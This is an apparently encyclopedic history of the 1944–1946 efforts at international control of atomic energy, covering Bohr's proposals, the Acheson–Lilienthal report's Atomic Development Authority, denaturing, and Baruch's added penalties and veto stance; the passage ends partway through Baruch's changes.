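# The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan as precedents for international control of dangerous technology

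## How the atomic bomb came before the United Nations, 1944–1946

In the 1940s, "international control of atomic energy" meant placing atomic weapons, and the materials and plants used to make them, under binding international rules or an international body. The most ambitious attempt came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In March the State Department published a report, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two officials who led the work. It proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous step in atomic energy. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an altered version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in August 1949. The computer scientist Bill Joy cited the episode in 2000 when he argued for giving up some lines of technology, and writers on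 artificial intelligence have since treated it as a missed chance, a design worth copying, or a warning.

### Why power and bombs share a path

Atomic bombs and nuclear power stations both get their energy from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain very heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction sustains itself and is called a chain reaction. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs.

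The Acheson–Lilienthal report, officially titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), explained to lay readers that uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium is slightly more abundant but cannot maintain one alone. With a fair amount of uranium to start the reaction, however, a reactor can turn thorium into an atomic explosive. Anyone who controlled all the uranium would therefore control atomic energy, and would monitor thorium mainly as insurance against uranium that had escaped control.

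Natural uranium cannot be used directly in a bomb because less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. To get material for a bomb, a country can separate out the uranium-235, as the Americans did during the war in enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Alternatively, it can load natural uranium into a reactor (then called a "pile"), where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which chemists extract.

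Both routes serve peaceful purposes as well. A reactor that produces heat for electricity also produces plutonium, and Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that a country able to build a reactor for power could build one to make plutonium for weapons. Barnard and colleagues called the peaceful and military lines of work "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A paper for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the Department of State later printed, warned that industrial use of atomic energy would bring any nation "within a short step" of the bomb. A treaty that banned only bombs would thus let its members get most of the way to having them.

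### Proposals before and after Hiroshima

President Franklin Roosevelt and his chief scientific organiser, Vannevar Bush, discussed "after-war control" of the bomb as early as October 1941 but then let the subject drop, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised it again after he escaped from occupied Denmark to England in the autumn of 1943 and the British government told him about the secret Anglo-American project. He met Prime Minister Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it.

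In a memorandum dated 3 July 1944, which he later quoted at length in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), Bohr argued that without an agreement any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He also thought the danger could help by giving countries that disagreed about nearly everything else a pressing common interest. If the wartime allies began consulting before anyone could use the weapon, they might build the confidence that a control system would later need. He did not think silence was achieving much, because he knew the Russians had been aware of the American work since 1942, according to *Postwar Planning*, an account of the project's last phase.

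Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that in 1944 Bohr gave no specifics on the stages of international control, verification, raw materials or the disposal of existing weapons. His second memorandum, in March 1945, went somewhat further. It proposed that scientific information be open to all, that every major industrial and military enterprise be open to international control, and that a standing committee of experts follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the safeguards. This asked a great deal of any government in 1945, and especially of Stalin's.

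Churchill opposed Bohr's idea. He saw an Anglo-American monopoly as the way to win the war and then secure the peace, and when he and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944, they rejected the idea in writing. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the bomb project, states that the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control "is not accepted". The two leaders also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

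Roosevelt showed this paper to none of his advisers, but Bush guessed roughly what it said after a meeting at the White House a few days later. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained that the president "had thought the matter only part way through". James Conant was president of Harvard and Bush's partner in running wartime science. Bush and Conant set out their own view in a memo on 30 September, at the urging of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. They wrote that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and proposed that all countries freely exchange scientific information, except for manufacturing and military details, under an international organisation whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, plant or military facility in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the memo to Roosevelt.

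Much of the later argument depended on Bush and Conant's estimate of how long the American monopoly would last. The United States could hold on to a monopoly that would last a generation, but if it would last only four years, there was a case for trading it while it was still worth something. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years. According to a record published by the Department of State, a Washington meeting in October 1945 heard that scientists expected the secret to last between five and fifteen years. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant were close to right and Groves was badly wrong, though spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb, had helped the Soviet effort.

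Scientists inside the project reached similar conclusions on their own. A group at the Chicago laboratory had called in 1944 for an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict. In June 1945 a committee there under the physicist James Franck wrote the Franck Report, which argued that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret indefinitely and that an arms race would follow. The report advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning. It proposed that the government either demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, to help prepare for international control, or hide its existence for as long as possible and use the extra years to build up a lead. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee, a group of officials Stimson had gathered to advise on the bomb, reconsidered the question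 on 21 June and saw no alternative to military use. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

The Interim Committee wanted to combine American superiority in atomic weapons with political agreements with the Soviet Union. Stimson wavered. In May he had told the committee that the bomb might be "a Frankenstein which would eat us up" or a means of securing peace. At the Potsdam conference in July, after some days of dealing directly with the Russians, he doubted that any control body could work if it had to rely on a state run by secret police. By 11 September he was recommending a direct approach to Moscow, after consultation with Britain. Patterson, his deputy and successor, described the idea in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* as an agreement to limit the bomb's use in war and encourage peaceful development, and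 fully supported it.

Bush supplied the missing machinery on 5 November 1945, in a memorandum to James Byrnes, the secretary of state. His contribution was to break control into stages:

- The United Nations would set up an agency to spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to one another's basic research.
- A United Nations inspection system would follow, with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants that ended with the most practical and most secret know-how. Nations would promise to use it only commercially.
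- The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

Each step would test good faith before the next, riskier one, and the country with the bombs would give them up last. Bush saw that other governments would ask what America was doing with its weapons in the meantime. *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, which Bush and Groves wrote as a supplement to the plan, tentatively proposed that the United States keep making bomb material but store it as plain metal bars, and invite inspectors to see it once a workable inspection system existed. The United States could not use the bars in a surprise attack, because turning them into bombs would take time, but it would face the same delay if it needed the bombs for any other purpose.

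Byrnes had until then been among the hawks. Zaidi and Dafoe, following the historian Gregg Herken, say he changed his mind because he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. He took up Bush's plan in December, but his own officials had loosened it considerably by allowing work on one stage to begin before the previous stage was complete.

### The Moscow agreement and the new commission

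On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, signed a declaration in Washington with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, which had shared in the wartime work on the bomb. The declaration publicly committed the three leaders to seeking international control. Their reasons were that the bomb's destructive power had no precedent, that no adequate military defence against it existed and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of it. They offered to share basic science with everyone but withheld industrial information until safeguards were in place, because most of it could also be used to make bombs. They asked the United Nations, whose charter fifty countries had signed that June, to create a commission to work out the safeguards.

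They still needed Soviet consent. Byrnes sought it at a conference of the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow, which ran from 16 to 26 December. The Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, then surprised him by agreeing to almost everything. They objected only to the choice of body the commission would answer to. The Americans had proposed the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, according to *Addison to Commonwealth Government* (1945), a cable to Australia from the British minister for the dominions. On 22 December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked for the Security Council instead, arguing that the charter gave it the main responsibility for keeping the peace. His draft, which survives with the Department of State's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945), would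 have attached the commission to the council to "work under its direction". Byrnes agreed the next day that the commission should report to the council. The final text gave the council power to direct the commission "in matters affecting security", which covered nearly everything a commission on atomic bombs was likely to discuss.

The General Assembly, meeting in London for its first session, adopted the text on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. It was the first resolution the assembly ever passed. It created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) and told it to make proposals on four matters, which Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reproduces:

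- the exchange of basic scientific information among all nations for peaceful ends;
- control of atomic energy as far as necessary to ensure that nations used it only for peaceful purposes;
- the removal of atomic weapons, and of other major weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals;
- effective safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied against those that cheated.

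The resolution did not set an order, so a government could read it as a call to abolish the bomb first or to build the safeguards first. Within six months, the two principal members were reading it in opposite ways.

Each country on the Security Council had one seat on the commission, and Canada had a seat even when it was not on the council. In 1946 the commission had twelve members: the council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), its six elected members (Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland), and Canada. Most of them tended to side with the United States.

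The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes Molotov's amendment as more than a procedural difference, because the Soviet Union could expect to lose votes in the assembly but could not be outvoted in the council. Under the charter, a council decision of substance needed seven of the eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so any one of the five could veto it by voting against it. The commission could adopt a report over Soviet objections, as it eventually did, but the report then went to the council, where Moscow could block it. Once an agreement was in place, a permanent member that broke the rules could also block the council from punishing it. The United States had the same veto. Even without the veto, no voting rule could have bound the Soviet Union to a treaty it declined to sign.

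### Washington prepares a plan as relations sour

On 7 January 1946, before the assembly voted, Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to study the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government" during the coming talks. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. At their first meeting, a week later, the members decided that they could not judge safeguards without a plan, and that the new commission would expect the American delegate to bring one. On 23 January they named five consultants to draft it. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, was its scientific expert, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical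 industries.

The consultants worked almost without a break for seven weeks, while American–Soviet relations worsened. In February the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed it when he defected the previous September. The case supported Bohr's point that secrecy would not hold, but it also made Americans warier of sharing anything. Later that month George Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, told Washington in his "Long Telegram" that the Soviet leadership did not believe in lasting coexistence with the capitalist world and would respect only strength. A wartime treaty required Soviet troops to leave Iran by 2 March, but some remained after that date. On 5 March Churchill, now out of office, said in a speech at Fulton, Missouri, with Truman on the platform, that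 an "iron curtain" had come down across Europe.

Meanwhile, the American army was sending its soldiers home quickly. Wu counts nearly seven million discharges by April 1946, and as the army shrank, the United States had to rely more on the bomb. Lilienthal's group dated its report 16 March, eleven days after Churchill's speech at Fulton.

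## What the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed

All five consultants signed the report, which does not identify who drafted each part. Besides Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, they were Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, vice president and technical director of the chemical company Monsanto; and Harry Winne, vice president in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. Thomas had been the Manhattan Project's general adviser on chemistry, and according to the Nuclear Museum's *David E. Lilienthal*, Winne had also worked on the project.

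According to Borghi (2019) in *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity*, Oppenheimer contributed extensively to the report and won over both the other consultants and Acheson's committee. He took much of his view of the bomb's politics from Bohr, who had come to Los Alamos in 1943. Oppenheimer had also sat on the panels behind two government reports that the consultants used, one on the peaceful uses of atomic energy and the other on which wartime secrets the United States could publish.

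The five consultants disagreed widely at first and expected only to list several schemes with their strengths and weaknesses. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned geologists and engineers, and learned the physics from the members who knew it. After a month they agreed that a plan was possible and on its essentials. Acheson's committee saw a first draft about 7 March, and two rounds of discussion and redrafting followed. Conant and Groves felt that the consultants had put too little emphasis on inspection, and Lilienthal accepted changes to meet their concern. When the State Department published the report on 28 March, Byrnes offered it as a basis for public discussion and not as a statement of policy. The consultants called it "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build".

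### Why inspectors could not police a ban

The consultants unanimously rejected a ban on atomic bombs enforced by international inspectors, though they had started from that idea and studied it in detail. Under such a scheme, governments would have kept running their own uranium mines, separation plants and reactors for peaceful purposes while inspectors checked that nothing went into bombs. After Hiroshima, many people's first thought was that governments should outlaw the bomb. Because peaceful and military work overlap for most of their course, a ban alone would have relied on each government's word, so most proposals added inspectors.

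Some of the report's objections to relying on inspection alone were technical. A government could divert material at any stage between the mine and the weapon, and no single checkpoint was reliable enough to make the others unnecessary. Inspectors would have to know each plant as well as the people who ran it. They would also have to keep up with the science, and an agency that only inspected would fall behind. Its inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of, and a government that planned to cheat would keep such a discovery secret.

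Inspection would also need a large staff. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by pumping uranium in gaseous form through porous barriers. They gave this figure only as an example and made no estimate for a whole country. The inspectors would have to read meters and account books, question individuals of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, engineers and probably students worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

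They also doubted that able people would take a job auditing foreigners for signs of bad faith. They considered the motive it offered "pathetically inadequate" to the work, and feared that it would attract the kind of man who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol that ended in 1933. Airlines, by contrast, had no trouble hiring good young people, because aviation was growing and had a future. The comparison supported the case for an agency that would develop atomic energy as well as police it.

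The consultants called national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty". A government with lawful reactors and enrichment plants would already have most of a bomb programme. Fear of this would give its neighbours a reason to start secret work of their own, even if they had signed the ban sincerely. Inspectors would then face many governments with strong motives to cheat, and each inspection would publicly challenge the inspected country's honesty. Quarrels over bribed, threatened or obstructed inspectors would be unavoidable. The consultants also expected countries to compete more fiercely for uranium than they already did for oil.

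The technical half of this case is stronger than the political half, which was a forecast. Nobody had yet tried to inspect an atomic industry, so the consultants could support the forecast only with less demanding cases of one organisation inspecting another. They called inspection a vital component of any system, but wanted to find other measures that would make the inspectors' task small enough to be feasible.

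### Making the mine itself the violation

The task of control could be limited because every route to a bomb began with uranium. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the problem had "definable boundaries". Thorium was useful only to someone who already had uranium, and both elements seemed to occur in high concentrations only under very special geological conditions, so an authority would need to survey and control only a limited part of the earth. They were answering a claim, reportedly made by one high official, that scientists would soon extract atomic energy from common materials such as clay. If that had been true, no authority could have kept watch over the raw material.

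The consultants considered the other known source of atomic energy, the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun, but set it aside because they did not expect anyone to reproduce the sun's conditions on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States achieved fusion in a test explosion in November 1952, but the device used a fission bomb to start the reaction, so it still depended on uranium. In any case, the consultants had claimed only that their boundaries would hold for a decade or two, and they thought it would be far easier to add a new material to a working system than to set up the system.

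The Acheson–Lilienthal report mainly proposed giving an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, the sole right to carry out the dangerous steps. No government or company could take any of them for any purpose. Under an ordinary ban, an inspector who found a uranium mine would have to work out whether the ore was going to a power station or a bomb factory. Under the report's rule, he would only have to find out whether the mine belonged to the Authority. If it did not, opening it was itself a violation and a "red light", and other governments could act without waiting to see where the ore went. The same rule applied to national plutonium reactors and enrichment plants, and interference with one of the Authority's own plants would be just as clear a signal.

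This would lengthen the warning time between a detectable breach and the violator's possession of a bomb. A country that opened a forbidden mine would still have to refine the ore, build and run a reactor or an enrichment plant, and make the bomb, whereas one that diverted plutonium from its own lawful reactor might be close to a weapon by the time anyone noticed.

The Authority would still have to detect secret mining. The consultants admitted that a government could hide a particular plant through camouflage or choice of site, but they thought no country could conceal a whole effort large enough to threaten anyone. The Authority's geologists would have a permanent right to resurvey any region as knowledge improved. If the Authority suspected a laboratory or factory that it had no right to enter, the consultants suggested that it take its evidence to a body such as the International Court,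 which could then ask the government to let inspectors in. A government that was cheating would have an obvious reason to refuse, and the consultants conceded that the idea raised "a host of questions".

### The line between safe and dangerous work

In their chapter on safe and dangerous activities, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants argued against giving the Authority control of everything atomic, down to the radioactive tracers used in medical research, though this would have been the simplest rule. They thought a complete monopoly would disrupt American industry, and that people would resent its restrictions and eventually stop supporting the plan. It would also cause a milder form of the irritation and deceit they expected from inspection. If much of the field stayed open, independent experts would remain in contact with the Authority's staff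 and protect the Authority from "bureaucratic inbreeding".

A bomb-maker has to obtain the raw material, produce plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality in sufficient quantity, and turn it into a weapon. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of these problems or could do so after a subtle alteration. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though a mine is useless to a bomb-maker without the plants needed for the later steps. They called an activity safe if, with minimal supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, whatever its operators intended.

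| Activity | Class | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium-235 | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting the plutonium | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority only |
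| Large power reactors that burn denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | Nations and companies, under licence |
| Small research reactors that use denatured fuel | Safe | Nations and companies, under licence |
| Radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | Anyone |

Large power reactors were the marginal case. A reactor loaded with plutonium or uranium-235, and no other uranium or thorium, would consume fissile material without making more. But an operator could cheat by replacing some of the reactor's inert structure with uranium or thorium, which would produce new fissile material. The consultants proposed that builders make those parts of iron or lead and fix them permanently in place, and that the Authority review the design and send inspectors.

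Licensed reactors would also depend on the Authority for their fuel, since only dangerous plants, which the Authority would run, could make it. Those plants would also generate power, and the consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. The Authority would therefore own about half of all atomic power, however freely it issued licences. The consultants expected new discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous activities in either direction. They raised but did not answer questions such as how the Authority could take back an activity that nations had already built up.

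### What denaturing was supposed to add

The consultants believed that the Authority could denature fissile material so that it would still work in a reactor but would not readily make a bomb. Distillers similarly denature industrial alcohol by adding something that makes it unfit to drink. For reasons of secrecy, the consultants did not explain how fissile material could be denatured.

The consultants acknowledged that an owner could remove the denaturant, although this would take complex installations and considerable engineering skill. Better bomb designs might also make the material explosive even with the denaturant in it. The consultants thought this doubtful and certainly impossible without a very large effort, but they added that developments "which do not appear to be in principle impossible" could change the situation. They gave this as an example of why the Authority had to keep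 reviewing the line between safe and dangerous work.

Many readers missed the qualifications. Time magazine called the consultants' statement about denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and said the plan's effectiveness depended on it. Groves then assembled twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to correct the public's impression. In a State Department press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they explained that denaturing meant adding another isotope, a form of the same element with the same chemistry but a different atomic weight. Ordinary chemical methods cannot separate isotopes, so a country that wanted its explosive back would need a smaller version of the Oak Ridge plants. They added that in some cases denaturing would not prevent a bomb but only make it much weaker.

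The scientists also estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years, or some months if the plant already existed. They therefore thought it unwise to count on even a year unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plant existed. The report had estimated that a country diverting the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs, but that estimate evidently applied to a country without an existing separation plant.

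*Time* had overstated the importance of denaturing, because the Authority would own the mines, the enrichment plants and the plutonium reactors whether or not it worked. But how much the Authority could safely leave to others did depend on denaturing. Without it, the Authority would have had to run all large power reactors itself instead of leasing out fuel for them, bringing the plan close to the complete monopoly that the consultants wanted to avoid. Baruch trusted denaturing less than the consultants did, and later experience supported his doubts.

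### The Atomic Development Authority

The Authority would have been a mining company, a manufacturer and a research institute as well as a regulator. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that it own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would mine the ore, run the refineries, hold the stockpiles and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary commercial channels. It would also build and operate every enrichment plant and plutonium reactor, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and at Hanford in Washington State.

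The Atomic Development Authority would plan the plants as well as guard them, so it could choose designs that made theft easy to notice. It might leave a deposit in the ground because the output would be hard to audit, or prefer one enrichment method to another because it was easier to audit. The consultants thought this was very important, since an outside inspector has to work with whatever factory the owner has built.

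The Authority would also study atomic explosives, and would be the only body in the world legally allowed to do so. The consultants reasoned that atomic weapon design was in its infancy, that nobody knew what further work might reveal, and that ignorance about such weapons was itself dangerous. They thought a ban on the research would be hard to enforce and would leave the Authority unable to recognise a new kind of threat. If the research had to go on somewhere, they preferred one international laboratory to several national ones.

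The Atomic Development Authority would license safe work and lease denatured fuel for it, while keeping ownership of the fuel. The lease would give the Authority's staff the right to enter the reactor building. They would come as engineers to offer advice, and the consultants expected them to learn more that way than a formal inspector would. The consultants foresaw systematic, large-scale inspection only for raw materials.

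The consultants gave much less detail about how the Authority would be governed. They placed it under the United Nations, with a charter, an internationally recruited staff and some supervising body, "perhaps the Security Council itself", that would oversee it roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They set out no punishments and did not discuss the veto, and Baruch made both subjects central to his own version. They also left it to the charter's drafters to decide how to compensate countries for their ore, which mines to work when the world did not need them all, and what to charge for power.

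### A balance of plants among countries

In 1946 all the large atomic plants were in the United States. The consultants observed that other countries could rely for their security only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own. They wanted the charter to spread the Authority's mines, plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations.

The consultants proposed this balance because a country might seize the plants on its soil. They did not believe that the Authority could defend its plants against the host government, and they thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. The plants in other countries would provide the protection, because if one country took over its share, its rivals could take over theirs and start level with it. In the chapter on organisation, which Atomic Archive also reproduces, the consultants estimated that even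 then a year or more would pass before anyone had enough bombs to influence the outcome of a war. To preserve that delay, the Authority would keep its stocks of weapon-grade material as small as was economically sensible, and would denature or dilute the rest where it could.

The drawback was that the Authority would have to build plants able to make bomb material in countries that had none, presumably including the Soviet Union. If the plan then collapsed, several powers would be about equally close to the bomb, whereas under the existing arrangement the United States had a long lead. The consultants still thought this an improvement, since they expected that lead to disappear anyway. They were also thinking mainly of strong countries. They wrote that no "major" power would have cause to feel insecure, but a small country with no plant on its territory to take over would have had to rely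 on others to respond.

### From a uranium mine to a power station

Suppose the plan is in full operation, Australia has uranium ore, and Denmark, which has little coal or water power, wants a reactor to generate electricity.

The Authority's geologists find the ore, and the Authority buys it in the ground or leases it, paying Australia on terms set by the charter. If anyone else starts to dig, the breach is visible at once, before they have taken any of the later steps towards a bomb.

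The Authority would mine uranium ore, refine it into metal, and own the metal. If someone stole uranium at this stage, the metal in storage would weigh less than the uranium in the ore. This discrepancy would be weaker evidence of a violation than an illegal mine, because all such accounts contain errors. The consultants allowed for these errors by proposing to control thorium too, as insurance against a substantial leak of uranium. A thief would also need an illegal reactor or enrichment plant to make the metal useful for a bomb.

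The metal then goes to one of the Authority's plutonium reactors, located in, say, France to keep the balance the charter requires. The Authority owns the reactor, the uranium and the plutonium that forms inside. The heat also generates electricity, which the French state takes over at the edge of the plant and distributes as it likes. The consultants regarded production plants as perhaps the most dangerous part of the chain, because their product could go straight into weapons. France could overpower the guards and take the plant, but everyone would know immediately, and the other powers would have a year or more to respond.

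Chemists working for the Authority extract the plutonium and then denature it. Between those two steps, the plutonium is closest to being usable in a bomb, so only a little of it can be kept at that stage if building a bomb after a seizure is to take a long time.

The consultants suggested that countries might bid for safe reactors, with those lacking cheap coal, oil or water power offering more. Denmark leases its fuel. The Danish government, or a company acting under it, owns the reactor, but the Authority still owns the plutonium, has approved the reactor's design and often sends engineers to visit. To make bombs, Denmark would have to shut the reactor down, clean the intensely radioactive waste out of the fuel, remove the denaturant and build a weapons plant. If the consultants were right about denaturing, the shutdown would reveal the attempt two or three years before the first few bombs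 were ready. Even an honest operator would have to keep returning to the Authority for fuel, because the reactor uses it up.

The Authority's plants would have needed several years to produce enough fissile material for the first licensed power reactors. The consultants welcomed this delay as time to learn which designs were safe.

### Ending the American monopoly

The report's last section covers the transition from the American monopoly to the finished system. Barnard and colleagues distinguished between steps that had to come in a certain order for the plan to work and steps whose order governments could negotiate.

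The Acheson–Lilienthal report fixed very little of the order in which the Authority would take up its work. Control of raw materials had to come first, because everything else depended on it, and the Authority would begin with a geological survey of the world. It should also set up laboratories early, supply tracers and small research reactors, and perhaps start keeping accounts of what the American plants produced. Its other work could begin at the same time or later. The charter might forbid certain steps until a number of years had passed, or until the Authority certified that it had raw materials under satisfactory control.

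The United States would have to share some knowledge before the Authority existed, because the other members of the UNAEC could not judge a plan they did not understand. The consultants compared what those members would need to know with a list of wartime secrets that a committee of project scientists had sorted into three classes in December 1945. Many of the facts were already public. The committee had recommended publishing the rest, either at once or eventually, on grounds of American interest alone and assuming no international control. The first disclosures would therefore bring forward releases that American scientists already favoured.

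In the letter it attached to the report, Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a country as much as one year if it could otherwise build atomic weapons in five. The committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build them in five years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years after the letter. The United States would disclose most of the remaining science when the Authority was established, the industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the construction of the bomb itself only at the last stage.

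The consultants were vaguer about physical assets. They listed what the United States would eventually have to give up or share: its raw materials, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, its bombs, its undenatured fissile material and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Some of these activities would cease, some property would pass to the Authority, and other countries would acquire equivalents of the rest. The report does not specify which would happen to the existing bombs, only that no nation would legally own atomic weapons once the plan was in full operation.

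The report sets no date for the end of American bomb production. Acheson's committee pointed out in its letter that the United States would have to stop making bombs "at some stage", but that the plan did not require it to stop when it made the proposal or when the Authority opened. The American government would decide when to stop in the light of world conditions. The consultants argued that the timing of such steps might determine whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They also assured American readers that if the scheme collapsed during the change-over, the United States would still have plants on its own soil and would be in a favourable position. Other governments could see from the report that they would have to admit the Authority's geologists at the first stage without knowing at which stage the United States would stop making bombs.

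## Baruch's changes, the Soviet counter-proposal and the end of the talks

In mid-March 1946, before the public had seen the Acheson–Lilienthal report, President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune on Wall Street and had advised presidents of both parties. Truman needed a negotiator whom Congress trusted, because any treaty would have to pass the Senate, and senators were already arguing over who should control atomic energy at home and how much the government could safely publish. According to Wu, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing after Baruch pledged in writing that the United States would neither sign a treaty nor release atomic secrets until safeguards existed.

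Baruch did not want to present other people's work. He resented the publication of the report because the public might take it for settled policy, which would make him a mere "messenger boy". He was satisfied only after Truman and Byrnes, the secretary of state, assured him that his own views would count. He and Truman later gave different accounts of how much power he had.

Baruch asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on as his advisers. They declined, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose him in public. He relied instead on businessmen he knew, including the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls. Hancock thought scientists carried the inflexibility of their field into politics and diplomacy, where it did harm. As a result, few of the people who had worked out the plan took part in negotiating it.

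### Baruch's quarrel with the report

Baruch's main complaint was that the report offered only a warning. If a country seized the Authority's plants, other governments would know at once, but nothing in the report obliged them to act. Oppenheimer discussed this with Baruch's team at Baruch's home on 5 April. He thought the American people would respond quickly to a violation. But Hancock wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation, by Mr. John M. Hancock* that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, and the other powers had not prepared. He doubted that the United States would have gone to war even if it had received the information officially.

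Baruch concluded that the treaty should fix the punishments in advance. Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed him when they met his team. Lilienthal granted that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson replied that no plan could give absolute security. The consultants expected about a year's warning before a violator had enough bombs to matter, while Baruch expected between three months and a year. Among the military chiefs Baruch consulted, General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that penalties would work or that other countries would accept them, while General Carl Spaatz of the air forces favoured them.

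At first Baruch had wanted to propose abolishing all major weapons. Byrnes told him that this would be "a serious mistake", and a senator on the atomic energy committee advised him to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that Baruch, limited to atomic weapons, then sought the tightest possible system for controlling them. Truman approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto over them.

Baruch's team also disliked the proposal that an international body own the world's uranium mines. Searls did not believe an authority could manage them all, and mining executives warned Baruch of trouble over wages and foreign managers. Hancock pointed out that some countries' economies depended on mines that produced uranium as a by-product, and that these countries would never hand the mines over. He preferred inspection to ownership. Acheson answered that the Russians would not accept a plan that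 relied mainly on inspection, and the two men left the matter unresolved. Baruch chose to call the Authority's power over raw materials "dominion", a word vague enough to cover several arrangements.

### The speech of 14 June 1946

Baruch presented the plan in New York at the first meeting of the UNAEC. He opened with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" and ended with fourteen numbered measures.

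Most of the measures in Baruch's speech came from the report. An international authority would own or manage every activity that was dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority would be allowed to study atomic explosives. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, and any dangerous plant that it did not run would be an "unambiguous danger signal". One of its first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, as the consultants had also proposed. Baruch kept denaturing but said the public seemed to have overestimated it as a safety measure.

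He made three changes of substance and settled one point that the consultants had left open.

The first change was punishment. Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties, "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible", for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
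- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

Baruch did not say what the penalties should be, but he mentioned the trials of German leaders then under way at Nuremberg as a model for punishing individuals. His team understood that the ultimate penalty for a state was war, though the speech did not say so explicitly.

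The second change followed from the first, because a permanent member of the Security Council could otherwise block its own punishment. Baruch declared that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for long debate. He said he was concerned with the veto only in atomic matters, but this still reversed the American position of the year before. When the allies were drafting the UN charter, American officials had looked for ways round the veto and given up, because the administration would not let other countries order American forces into action without its consent.

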